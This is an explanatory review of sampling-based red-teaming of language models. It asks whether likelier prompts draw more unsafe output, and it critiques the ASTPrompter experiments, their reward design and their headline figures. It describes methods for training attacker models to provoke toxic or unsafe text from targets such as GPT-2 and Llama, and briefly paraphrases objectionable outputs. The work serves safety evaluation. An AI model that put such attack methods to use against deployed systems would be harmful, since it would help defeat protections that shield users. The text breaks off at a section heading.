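# Do likelier prompts draw more unsafe output from language models? Evidence from sampling-based red-teaming

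## Prompt likelihood, unsafe rate and sampling-based red-teaming

Red-teaming a language model means probing it for harmful output so that its developers can find faults before its users do. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to provoke bad behaviour from chat models at the AI company Anthropic, and published the resulting 38,961 attacks. Software can run far more of these tests than people can. One model writes prompts, the model under test replies, and a classifier flags the harmful replies.

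Red-teaming prompts range from lines that could come next in any online conversation to strings that hardly anyone would type. Knowing which kind draws more harmful output would help testers decide where to focus, but researchers have reported evidence in both directions. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the experiments define "likely" differently and make different comparisons.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

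Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Because the program draws each token at random, the same opening can lead to different continuations.

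Whoever runs the program can lower a setting called temperature, which shifts probability towards the tokens that were already most likely. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

The model can also score text that it did not write. A program feeds in the text, reads off the probability of each token given the ones before it, and multiplies these probabilities. A prompt's probability under the tested model is this product. For example, after "So long and thanks for", the two tokens "all the" have a joint probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

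A base model is trained only to continue text. The chatbots that most people use are base models that were trained further to follow instructions, and usually to refuse some of them. Researchers tend to call the text that a base model continues a prefix and the text given to a chatbot a prompt.

### The sampling loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, set the pattern for automated red-teaming. A generator supplies prompts, and the target, the model under test, replies to each one. A judge, usually a model trained to classify text, scores each reply as safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of replies the judge scores as unsafe.

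Their first generator was a pretrained model that had not been trained to attack. They gave it the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and sampled continuations until they had half a million distinct questions. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The judge flagged 18,444 of its replies (3.7%) as offensive, although only about 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves.

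They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever scores highly. The score was the judge's verdict on the target's reply. In the most aggressive setting, the unsafe rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the generator had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The 40% rate therefore mostly reflects repeated tests of one weakness.

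Prompts can also come from a human-written dataset. Perez and colleagues tried 2,598 opening questions from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, written by paid human adversaries to provoke chatbots. Untuned models, trained attackers and human-written datasets can all supply prompts to the same red-teaming loop, so they can be compared.

The judge deserves suspicion, especially when harm is rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

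TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true unsafe rate, TPR is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The measured rate is then 0.018 + 0.049, or 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the flagged outputs are harmless.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the judge's errors may not affect all prompts equally, because nonsensical text in a prompt can produce muddled replies, which judges sometimes mistake for harmful ones. When an experiment compares likely prompts with unlikely ones, a difference in the judge's accuracy can therefore look like a difference in the target's safety.

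Sampling many prompts differs from searching for one prompt that breaks the target model. Some searches use the target's internal gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. Perez and colleagues note that these searches can end in nonsensical character sequences. Such a sequence is enough to prove that a failure exists. In an overview of testing for self-driving cars and aircraft systems, Stanford AI Lab separates three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A single worst prompt achieves only the first. A large sample can also support an estimate of probability, if it resembles the situations the system will encounter.

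Studies must also count unsafe outputs the same way for their results to be comparable. If a prompt draws unsafe output 1% of the time, the chance of at least one unsafe output in K tries is 1 − 0.99^K. Chouldechova and colleagues work this out for 392 tries, a number they take from a published attack, and get 98%. Both figures describe the same prompt, so comparing one researcher's 98% with another's 1% doesn't show which prompt is more dangerous.

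### Log perplexity

Raw probability is an awkward measure of how likely a prompt is, since every additional token multiplies in another number below one and long texts come out vanishingly improbable however plain they are. Researchers therefore average over tokens. For a text x of n tokens, with natural logarithms,

log perplexity(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

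It is the average negative log probability per token, so a lower value means a likelier prompt. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity as e raised to this number. If the prompt follows earlier text, every probability in the sum is also conditional on that text.

For "all the", the negative logs of 0.44 and 0.77 are 0.82 and 0.26, so the log perplexity is their average, 0.54, and the perplexity is about 1.7. This can be read as the number of equally probable tokens that would leave the model as uncertain at each step.

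Because log perplexity is an average, small gaps in it hide large gaps in the probability of the whole text. To recover the ratio between two texts of equal length, multiply the gap by the number of tokens and then exponentiate:

| Gap in log perplexity | Ratio of perplexities | Ratio of probabilities, 10 tokens | Ratio of probabilities, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | about 400 | about 163,000 |
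| 1.0 | 2.7 | about 22,000 | about 485 million |

The 0.6 row matters in practice because it matches a gap reported in *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study that trained an attacker to write prefixes that were both likely and harmful in effect. The attacker's prefixes had a mean log perplexity of 3.667, against 3.067 for those of an untuned model. The paper describes this as "almost no change". That is defensible per token, since the perplexity goes from about 21 to about 39. But if two ten-token prefixes had those values, the target would produce the attacker's prefix about 400 times less often than the untuned model's.

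The same mistake can also understate a method's advantage. The abstract of *ASTPrompter* describes the attacker's inputs as 2.1 times more likely than a rival method's. This is a ratio per token, because the rival's mean of 4.415 differs from the attacker's by 0.748, and e^0.748 is 2.1. Over ten tokens, the ratio grows to roughly 1,800.

When two prefixes differ in length, the one with the higher log perplexity can still be the more probable as a whole. A five-token prefix with a log perplexity of 4.4 has a total negative log probability of 22, while a ten-token prefix at 3.1 has a total of 31. The shorter prefix is therefore about 8,000 times more probable. Log perplexity measures how predictable a text is from one token to the next, so it is a safe measure of how often a text would turn up only among texts of similar length.

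Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are hard to compare exactly between models that split text into tokens differently, because the models average over different numbers of tokens. Scoring all the prompts with one target model avoids this problem.

### Three meanings of "likely"

So far, "likely" has meant probable under the target model, which might well have written the text itself at that point. Red-teaming papers also use "likely", or similar words such as "natural" and "realistic", for two other properties.

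One of these is fluency under some other model. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual training objective for an attacker as the expected harm score minus a penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the attacker and π_ref is a reference model, normally the pretrained model from which the attacker started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence grows as the attacker's distribution over text moves away from the reference model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the attacker from producing gibberish. In one of the paper's experiments, the reference and the target were both the small model GPT-2, so the penalty depended on likelihood under the target. In another, the target was Dolly-7B, but the penalty still kept the attacker close to GPT-2. Text that is fluent under one model will often be fairly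 probable under another, but when the reference and target differ, the objective doesn't measure how probable the text is under the target.

The remaining property is being common among users. This is probably what most people think of when they hear that a harmful prompt is "likely", but a prompt can be likely under the target model and rare among users, or the reverse. A model can predict the text of a standard software licence almost perfectly once it has begun, but few people open a conversation by reciting one. Hurried questions full of typing errors are common among users, but a model assigns their tokens low probability.

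The data give some support to the distinction. Hardy and colleagues found that human-written prompts from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset had a mean log perplexity of 4.275 under their target model, well above the 3.067 for the untuned model's own text. This comparison deserves less weight for two reasons. The people who wrote the dataset were trying to provoke a chatbot, so their prompts are a poor guide to what ordinary users type. Hardy and colleagues also sampled from their models at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the less probable tokens at each step, which would lower the log perplexity of model-written text. Still, it would be rash to treat a low log perplexity as evidence that people will type the prompt.

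### How often a prompt occurs and how often it does harm

Two quantities keep these matters apart. Let p(x) be how often prompt x occurs in use, as a share of all prompts, and let h(x) be its unsafe rate, the probability that one output sampled in reply to x is unsafe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call h(x) the elicitation probability. The direct way to estimate it is to draw many outputs for the same prompt and take the share that show the behaviour. Because that is expensive, Jones and colleagues mostly use a cheaper stand-in: the probability that the model gives to one specific harmful output, or to a telling keyword within it. In terms of p and h, expected harm is

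H = Σ p(x) h(x)

with the sum running over all prompts. It gives the average number of unsafe outputs per prompt in use.

A likely prompt can produce more unsafe outputs in total than an unlikely one, even if it draws them at a much lower rate. Suppose that one prompt makes up a thousandth of all traffic and draws unsafe output 0.5% of the time, while another makes up one part in ten million and draws it 80% of the time. Over a billion prompts, the first occurs a million times and produces about 5,000 unsafe outputs, while the second occurs a hundred times and produces about 80. So p alone can justify testing likely prompts, even if h is no higher for them than for others. Whether h rises or falls with likelihood is a separate empirical question, on which the experiments seem to disagree.

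The sampling loop measures H only if its prompts arrive in the right proportions. If the generator produces prompt x with frequency q(x), the loop estimates Σ q(x) h(x). Replacing an untuned generator with a trained attacker changes q but not h(x) for any prompt. The chatbot was therefore no less safe when Perez and colleagues' estimate rose from 3.7% to over 40%.

Expected harm is a limited measure. It counts all unsafe outputs equally, so a rude remark weighs as much as working instructions for a poison. Jones and colleagues argue that, for the most serious harms, a single failure can be catastrophic, so they track the largest h(x) among the prompts as well as the chance of at least one failure. Another limit is that p can change, since an odd string that almost nobody would invent can become common within days if someone posts it as a working attack. Evaluation sets also typically contain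 hundreds or thousands of prompts, compared with billions a day in real use, which makes small values of h hard to estimate.

### Three forms of the question

Whether likelier prompts draw more unsafe output can mean three different things, depending on what the experimenter varies.

In a comparison between generators, the experimenter runs prefixes from several sources, such as an untuned model, a trained attacker and a human-written dataset, against the same target and judge. The experimenter computes one mean log perplexity and one unsafe rate for each generator, then checks whether the generators with likelier prefixes have higher unsafe rates. But generators differ in much besides likelihood. A dataset that people wrote to provoke chatbots differs in topic and tone from an untuned model's continuations, and either difference could account for a gap in the unsafe rate.

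Comparing prefixes from one generator keeps the source the same. The experimenter sorts the prefixes by log perplexity, divides them into bands and computes the unsafe rate in each band. This comparison comes closest to measuring how h(x) varies with likelihood, though subject matter can still differ between bands.

In a comparison along a trade-off, the experimenter trains the same attacker several times with different rewards. In *ASTPrompter*, the reward is a harm score plus the prefix's average log probability per token under the target, multiplied by a likelihood weight γ. Lowering γ makes likelihood count for less relative to harm. The experimenter records the final log perplexity and unsafe rate at each setting, which shows how much less likely the attacker's prompts become as training puts more weight on harm.

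These comparisons can give opposite results on the same target with the same judge. Hardy and colleagues report that prefixes with lower perplexity drew unsafe output more often, and also that training an attacker for harm alone raised the perplexity of what it wrote. The two findings are compatible because the first comes from sorting each generator's prefixes into perplexity bands and the second from varying γ.

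## Toxicity experiments on GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama

In the third version of *ASTPrompter*, Hardy and colleagues trained attackers against GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019), the larger GPT-2 XL, TinyLlama (a small open-source model), and Meta's Llama. All four were base models, so none had been trained to refuse. The final version, published in November 2025, uses a different judge, so its unsafe rates aren't comparable with the third version's.

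The first three letters of the name stand for adaptive stress testing, a method engineers developed for aircraft and later applied to self-driving cars.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, because a tester who controls everything around a car can nearly always make it crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No driving system could avoid that collision, so finding it reveals little about the system.

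The method needs a simulator that contains the system under test and a probabilistic model of its surroundings. A search program, the solver, decides what the surroundings do at each step, such as how a pilot turns or where a pedestrian walks. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out, the simulator then returns how likely that choice was and whether a failure has occurred, and the solver learns from both by reinforcement learning. Its goal is to find, among all sequences of events a₁ … a_T that end in failure, the one with the highest value of

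p(a₁ | s₁) × p(a₂ | s₂) × … × p(a_T | s_T)

where s_t is the state of the simulation at step t.

Lee and colleagues turned this goal into a reward. At each step, the solver receives log p(a | s). These terms sum to the log of the product of the step probabilities, so a higher total means a likelier sequence. At the end, the solver receives a fixed bonus if a failure occurred, or a penalty equal to the simulation's distance from failure if none did. With a large enough bonus, finding any failure raises the reward most, and after that the solver can increase it only by finding likelier failures.

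They tried this on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 18 of 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a separate test with limited computing time, random simulation found none. The 18% is the search's success rate and doesn't measure how often aircraft nearly collide, since the encounters started from positions that made a near miss likely.

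Any claim that a failure is likely depends on how the environment is modelled. Lee and colleagues learned their model from radar data covering all US airspace, but it was still incomplete. In some simulated collisions, a pilot suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft. These collisions are even rarer in reality than in the model, because real pilots receive early traffic alerts that the simulator left out.

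*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used a cruder model for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The simulated pedestrian held course on average, and the solver's penalty grew as the pedestrian's movements or the car's sensor errors moved further from their expected values under the model. The car's driving program ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and the solver learned to exploit this. Koren and colleagues concede that a real pedestrian's behaviour could also depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

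### The three-part reward

In *ASTPrompter*, the system under test is the target model, the attacker's text corresponds to the pedestrian's movements, and a failure is toxic output. Hardy and colleagues had no model of what users type, which would have been the equivalent of the pedestrian model. They instead measured likelihood under the target itself. This is defensible for a base model, which can write every part of a conversation and so might produce a high-probability prefix on its own before generating something toxic.

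The attacker's reward for one turn is

R = α T(y) + ζ T(x, y) + γ × (1/n) log p(x | c)

where c is the conversation so far, x is the attacker's prefix of n tokens, y is the target's output, and T is a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The first term rewards toxic output from the target. The next scores the prefix and the output together, to catch exchanges in which each half is harmless alone. The last is the prefix's log perplexity under the target with its sign reversed, multiplied by the likelihood weight γ.

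Hardy and colleagues set α to 1, ζ to 0.5 and γ to 0.1. Raising a prefix's log perplexity by 1 therefore lowers the reward by 0.1, which a rise of 0.1 in the target's toxicity score would offset. This lets the attacker trade likelihood against toxicity, whereas in the aviation reward no gain in likelihood could make up for failing to find a collision.

Another difference is that the attacker's penalty is divided by n, so it depends only on how unlikely the average token is, whereas the aviation solver's penalty adds up over every unlikely event in a sequence. The attacker may therefore converge on something other than the most probable sequence that leads to a toxic reply.

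The combined term also has the side effect of rewarding the attacker for writing toxic text even when the target replies harmlessly. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers generally used toxic prefixes to draw toxic output.

The toxicity scores come from Detoxify, an open-source classifier. According to the paper, Detoxify scores text without its context, tends to flag profanity, and often misses toxicity that isn't explicit. Hardy and colleagues used it both to train the attackers and to evaluate them. If an attacker had learned to exploit Detoxify's sensitivity to swear words, the evaluation would have counted that as success.

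### Reddit roll-outs and preference training

Each training conversation opens with text from a collection of Reddit discussions. The full collection has 3,103 items. Hardy and colleagues used 60% of them for training, after removing openings that Detoxify scored as toxic. The attacker can't choose the opening, so it has to steer an ordinary conversation already under way.

The attacker writes two continuations of the opening, and the target continues each. The reward ranks the two results. The attacker then writes two new continuations in each branch, and the process repeats. Over three turns, a single opening produces 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 ranked pairs.

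From these pairs the attacker learns through identity preference optimization (IPO), a method of training a model on comparisons between two texts. Let m be the amount by which the attacker favours the winning text over the losing one, relative to the untuned model it started from:

m = log [p_attacker(winner) / p_attacker(loser)] − log [p_untuned(winner) / p_untuned(loser)]

Training reduces (m − 1/(2β))², where β controls how far the attacker may move from its starting point. Hardy and colleagues set β to 0.01, so training pushes the margin m towards 50 for every pair. The formula doesn't include the size of the reward, so a text that won narrowly gets the same target margin as one that won easily. When neither branch turns toxic, both toxicity scores are close to zero, so likelihood will often decide the winner even though its weight is only 0.1.

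Hardy and colleagues generated new preference pairs in every round, so that the attacker trained on the target's responses to its current behaviour. But untuned models rarely provoke toxic output, so early rounds would have contained few successes to learn from. To speed up training, they drew on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 English prompts known to elicit toxic text. They cut a prompt at a random token, gave the attacker the first part, and used the attacker's continuation as the loser and the original continuation as the winner.

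The paper calls this weak supervision. Such a pair replaced one from the roll-outs with a probability of 0.5. About half of the training comparisons therefore did not use the reward, and favoured the dataset's text no matter how low a probability the target assigned it.

### Toxicity by generator

In the evaluation, each generator supplied prefixes over three turns. Besides the trained attackers and untuned models, Hardy and colleagues tested human-written prompts from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset and a copy of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned to imitate RealToxicityPrompts. The percentage columns in the paper's results table use inconsistent units, so the affected rows are unreliable for unsafe rates. The mean toxicity score of the target's output does not have this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL.

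| Target | Generator | Mean log perplexity | Mean target toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL attacker, trained against GPT-2 XL | 1.881 | 0.192 |
| GPT-2 | Untuned GPT-2 | 3.082 | 0.035 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 attacker, trained against GPT-2 | 3.095 | 0.331 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 fine-tuned on toxic prompts | 4.049 | 0.117 |
| GPT-2 | Human-written prompts | 4.447 | 0.054 |
| GPT-2 XL | Untuned GPT-2 | 3.455 | 0.037 |
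| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 attacker, trained against GPT-2 XL | 3.547 | 0.441 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 fine-tuned on toxic prompts | 4.139 | 0.158 |
| GPT-2 XL | Human-written prompts | 4.205 | 0.088 |

Against GPT-2, the trained GPT-2 attacker and the untuned model wrote prefixes of almost the same likelihood, yet the attacker's prefixes drew output with a mean toxicity score more than nine times as high. The difference in log perplexity therefore doesn't explain why the attacker's prefixes were more effective. The paper's text gives that difference as 0.001, while its table shows 0.013. Neither figure means much, because all the results come from a single random seed, and another training run might well have moved the average by more than that.

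Across all five generators, a prompt's likelihood poorly predicts the toxicity of the output it draws. The GPT-2 XL attacker wrote by far the most likely prefixes but ranked second for output toxicity. The human-written prompts were the least likely and drew output only slightly more toxic than the untuned model's text did. The other generators continued a Reddit conversation, whereas the human-written prompts came from arguments with chatbots. Hardy and colleagues presented these arguments to the target one turn at a time, with earlier turns attached.

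The results for TinyLlama and Llama come as unsafe rates. The usable TinyLlama figures cover two generators:

| Target | Generator | Mean log perplexity | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Trained attacker | 2.094 | 88.8% |
| TinyLlama | Untuned model | 2.568 | 2.9% |
| Llama | Trained attacker | 2.801 | 8.0% |
| Llama | Untuned model | 3.170 | 2.2% |
| Llama | Human-written prompts | 4.904 | 9.0% |
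| Llama | Attacker trained on GPT-2 | 4.936 | 45.4% |

On TinyLlama, the attacker's prefixes were more likely than the untuned model's and drew unsafe output about 30 times as often.

Training for toxicity can produce likelier text than an untuned model writes, because sampling from an untuned model yields a mixture of more and less predictable continuations, and an attacker can lower its log perplexity by sticking to the predictable ones. At the extreme, this means repetition. In the GPT-2 experiment, the attacker's lowest log perplexity was 0.009, or an average probability of about 99% per token. Text that predictable is probably repetitive, although the untuned model's lowest value was similar, at 0.007. Neither log perplexity nor the unsafe rate would penalize repetition.

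On Llama, the most likely prefixes again came from the attacker trained against that target, but they drew unsafe output in only 8.0% of cases, slightly less often than the human-written prompts. The attacker trained on GPT-2 wrote the least likely prefixes of the four generators and drew unsafe output most often, in 45.4% of cases. These results suggest nearly the reverse of the TinyLlama results, which on their own might suggest that more likely prefixes are more dangerous.

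An attacker that had earned no reward for likelihood under Llama provoked it 45.4% of the time, so Llama's own attacker did poorly because of what it had learned, not because Llama was hard to provoke. Hardy and colleagues saw a milder version of this with the GPT-2 XL attacker, whose prefixes were likelier than the GPT-2 attacker's but less effective. They suggest that the larger model was more sensitive to fluent text, so training ended in a compromise with more likelihood and less toxicity. The same could have happened with Llama.

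Which of the two attackers found the more important failures depends on what "likely" means. Their log perplexities differ by 2.135, a factor of about 8.5 per token. If two ten-token prefixes had those values, Llama would produce the likelier one nearly two billion times as often. That difference easily outweighs an unsafe rate five or six times lower if the concern is what Llama writes when it continues its own text, but it has no clear meaning if the concern is users.

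The GPT-2 results also show that prompts likely under one model can be much less likely under another. The attacker trained against GPT-2 produced prompts with a mean log perplexity of 3.095 under that model, while the one Hardy and colleagues transferred from GPT-2 to Llama produced prompts with a mean of 4.936 under Llama. Part of this gap may come from differences in how the two models split text into tokens.

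These unsafe rates do not apply to chat assistants. A base model given a string of insults will often produce more insults, because such text usually continues that way, whereas an assistant trained to refuse might object politely.

### Removing parts of the reward

Hardy and colleagues removed each part of the training in turn and retrained the attacker to see what that part contributed, with GPT-2 as both attacker and target.

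| Part removed | Mean log perplexity | Mean target toxicity | Mean combined toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.095 | 0.331 | 0.853 |
| Reward for target toxicity (α = 0) | 2.887 | 0.297 | 0.829 |
| Reward for combined toxicity (ζ = 0) | 2.747 | 0.051 | 0.095 |
| Reward for likelihood (γ = 0) | 3.971 | 0.736 | 0.932 |
| Weak supervision | 3.038 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Likelihood reward and weak supervision | 3.996 | 0.819 | 0.952 |

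Removing the likelihood reward more than doubled the mean toxicity of the target's output, from 0.331 to 0.736, and raised the prefixes' log perplexity from 3.095 to 3.971. This made the prefixes about 2.4 times less likely per token, or roughly 6,400 times less likely over ten tokens. The result is the clearest evidence in the paper that an attacker loses some effectiveness when it has to write likely text. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each row has only one seed, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to the seed.

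Hardy and colleagues say the less constrained attacker's text quickly degenerated into a list of sexual terms and curse words. Detoxify's bias towards profanity probably helped such lists score highly. The lists were still likelier under GPT-2, on average, than the human-written prompts, which had a log perplexity of 4.447.

The rest of the table suggests that the combined reward contributed most to the target's toxicity. Without it, the target's mean toxicity fell from 0.331 to 0.051, barely above the 0.035 for an untuned generator. Without the reward for target toxicity, it fell only to 0.297, a difference that might disappear with another seed. Hardy and colleagues explain the larger drop by arguing that toxic output was too rare for the attacker to learn from the target's replies alone. With the combined reward, the attacker could start by writing something toxic itself, which was easier.

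Weak supervision had a less consistent effect. It raised target toxicity from 0.236 to 0.331 when the reward included likelihood, but lowered it from 0.819 to 0.736 when the reward did not. Examples from a dataset may have been of little use to an attacker that was free to write anything.

The ablation also raises a doubt about how well the training worked. Putting the table's averages into the full reward, with the paper's weights, gives the standard attacker

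0.331 + 0.5 × 0.853 − 0.1 × 3.095 = 0.448

and the attacker trained without the likelihood term

0.736 + 0.5 × 0.932 − 0.1 × 3.971 = 0.805

The attacker trained without the likelihood term scored far higher than the standard attacker on the full reward, which includes that term, so the standard attacker was evidently far from the best available balance between likelihood and effectiveness. The preference training is a likely reason. It discards the size of each win, so likelihood could decide many comparisons between two harmless branches and have much more influence than its weight of 0.1 suggests. Better training might find prefixes that are as likely as the standard attacker's and considerably more effective. If so, the ablation overstates how much effectiveness is lost by rewarding likelihood.

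The GPT-2 ablation compares only two likelihood weights, 0.1 and zero. Hardy and colleagues also trained attackers against TinyLlama at a range of weights. As with GPT-2, a heavier weight gave likelier prefixes and less toxic output. They plotted the results but described only this direction in the text, so the sweep is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it is.

Changing the weight had no clear effect on the attackers' tactics. Across the experiments, Hardy and colleagues saw the attackers steer conversations towards politics, sexual content or profanity, usually by the third turn.

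## The Llama 3.1 experiment that found more harm at low perplexity

Hardy and colleagues report in the final version of their paper (*Findings of EMNLP 2025*) that prefixes with lower perplexity drew unsafe output more often with every generator they tried. If that is right, likely prefixes are individually more dangerous, in addition to occurring more often.

### A new judge and a new rival

As before, the attacker continued Reddit conversations over three turns and earned reward for both harm and likelihood. The main target was now Llama 3.1 8B, a base model with eight billion parameters. The judge was Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify messages between people and AI systems as safe or unsafe. It estimates the probability that a text is unsafe, and an output counts as unsafe when that probability exceeds 0.5.

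Changing the judge matters a good deal for this target because Llama 3.1's objectionable output often contained no slurs or swear words. In one exchange that Hardy and colleagues reprint, the conversation drifts to religion and ends by presenting fear of Muslims as understandable. In another, a goodbye kiss ends with one person locking the other in a room. Neither contains profanity, so Detoxify could easily miss both. Llama Guard should do better, though it was designed for conversations with assistants, and here it scored continuations of Reddit threads. Hardy and colleagues add that, like Detoxify, it scores text without its context.

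The experiment adds a comparison with AdvPrompter, a method that Anselm Paulus and colleagues introduced in 2024, in which one language model learns to write attacks on another. Hardy and colleagues adapted it to a target that continues text. In their version, the attacker wrote prefixes, a filter kept the ones that drew toxic output, and the attacker trained only on those. The *ASTPrompter* attacker trained on ranked pairs, so it also learned what to avoid.

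The other prompt sources were an untuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a copy fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts, and the human-written prompts in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

### Five generators against one target

| Generator | Mean log perplexity | Lowest and highest | Unsafe rate, target's output | Unsafe rate, prefix and output together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 3.067 | 0.686 to 14.086 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
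| Fine-tuned on toxic prompts | 3.527 | 0.445 to 7.150 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| *ASTPrompter* attacker | 3.667 | 0.841 to 7.551 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Human-written prompts | 4.275 | 0.445 to 14.201 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| AdvPrompter | 4.415 | 3.014 to 7.769 | 5.7% | 13.0% |

Likelihood barely predicts harm here. The untuned model wrote the most likely prefixes and had the lowest unsafe rate. The human-written prompts were much less likely but had a similarly low unsafe rate, and the attacker with by far the highest unsafe rate was in the middle of the likelihood range. The correlation between mean log perplexity and unsafe rate is about −0.1, or about +0.1 without the *ASTPrompter* attacker. Five points are too few to establish a correlation, and these five show no obvious trend.

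Some of the gaps are also too small to interpret. Every unsafe rate in the table is a multiple of 0.1%, which would fit a sample of 1,000 outputs per generator. If so, the untuned model and the human-written prompts differ by four unsafe outputs, 30 against 26. All the results come from a single seed.

The last column, which shows how often the judge flagged the prefix and output together, predicts the target's behaviour much better than likelihood does. Ranking the generators by this combined rate gives the same order as ranking them by the rate for the target's output alone. Part of this agreement is automatic, since the combined text includes the output. But the combined rate is higher than the output's own rate by 18 percentage points for the *ASTPrompter* attacker, 12 for the fine-tuned model and 7 for AdvPrompter. For the untuned model and the human-written prompts, it is slightly lower.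 The excess presumably comes from what the generators wrote themselves. The generators that wrote more unsafe text also drew more unsafe output from the target, as one would expect of a base model.

The prompts written by paid adversaries drew little unsafe output. In the earlier version of the experiment, with Detoxify as judge, the same dataset drew toxic output from Llama in 9.0% of cases. The rate may be lower here because Llama Guard flags rudeness less often than Detoxify does, and provoking a chatbot often produces rudeness.

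### Which baseline each headline number uses

According to the abstract, the attacker succeeded 5.1 times as often on Llama while its inputs were 2.1 times more likely. The two numbers describe different comparisons, although the abstract reads as if they describe the same one.

The 2.1 is the per-token likelihood ratio between the attacker and AdvPrompter, the generator with the least likely prefixes. The fivefold unsafe rate compares the attacker with the most successful baseline, the model fine-tuned on toxic prompts. The body of the paper gives this ratio as 5.27 (39.0 divided by 7.4). The fine-tuned model's prefixes were about 1.15 times as likely per token as the attacker's, or about four times as likely over ten tokens.

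Working out both ratios against each baseline gives a clearer picture:

| *ASTPrompter* attacker compared with | Ratio of unsafe rates | Ratio of likelihood per token |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 15.0 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic prompts | 5.3 | 0.87 |
| Human-written prompts | 13.0 | 1.8 |
| AdvPrompter | 6.8 | 2.1 |

The headline result would have been stronger if both figures had come from the same baseline. Compared with AdvPrompter, the attacker succeeded 6.8 times as often, with prefixes 2.1 times as likely per token. It also beat the human-written prompts on both measures. But the results don't support the claim in the paper's conclusion that the method "outperforms all baselines on likelihood and attack efficacy", because two of the four baselines produced likelier text.

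The abstract's figure of 5.1 is harder to trace, because it doesn't match the ratio of any two unsafe rates in the results. Dividing the attacker's mean unsafe probability (0.425) by the mean for human-written prompts (0.084) gives 5.06, but that may be a coincidence.

The results table swaps the citations for AdvPrompter and the human-written prompts, but the row labels are probably correct. The row labelled as human-written runs from 0.445 to 14.201, a spread that seems natural for a dataset with many authors. The AdvPrompter row is much narrower, as one would expect from a single trained model. If the labels were switched too, the ratio would be 2.1 against the human-written prompts and 1.8 against AdvPrompter.

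It is also unclear which conversations Hardy and colleagues used. They say in the text that they evaluated on the held-out test portion of the Reddit data, but in the table's caption they name the validation portion. The attacker in the table used a likelihood weight of 0.25. If they chose that weight for its results on the same conversations, 39.0% is somewhat inflated. The gap between 39.0% and 7.4% is too large for this to explain, though, so there is little doubt that the attacker is better at drawing unsafe output.

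### Training for harm raises perplexity

To see how likelihood and harm trade off, Hardy and colleagues trained attackers with likelihood weights between 0 and 1 and plotted each one's mean log perplexity against its mean unsafe rate. Attackers with low weights drew more unsafe output and wrote less likely prefixes. The GPT-2 ablation and the TinyLlama sweep had shown the same pattern, but this experiment used a larger model and a different judge. The agreement makes it hard to attribute the pattern to Detoxify's oversensitivity to swear words.

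Hardy and colleagues call the curve an efficient frontier, an economics term for the set of options where any gain on one measure requires a loss on the other. A sweep over weights can't establish this, because it only shows what one training method achieved at each setting. Another attacker could do better on both measures, and the transfer results described below include one that does.

Hardy and colleagues also draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from this curve. After saying that likely prefixes succeed more often and that training for success makes prefixes less likely, they write that "optimizing one alone will reduce the efficacy of the attacks". This is right about likelihood, because an attacker trained for likelihood alone isn't rewarded for causing harm. But an attacker trained for harm alone is at the end of the curve with the *highest* unsafe rate. Leaving out likelihood makes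 its prefixes less likely but no less effective, unless "efficacy" is meant to include likelihood.

### Counts and rates in the perplexity bands

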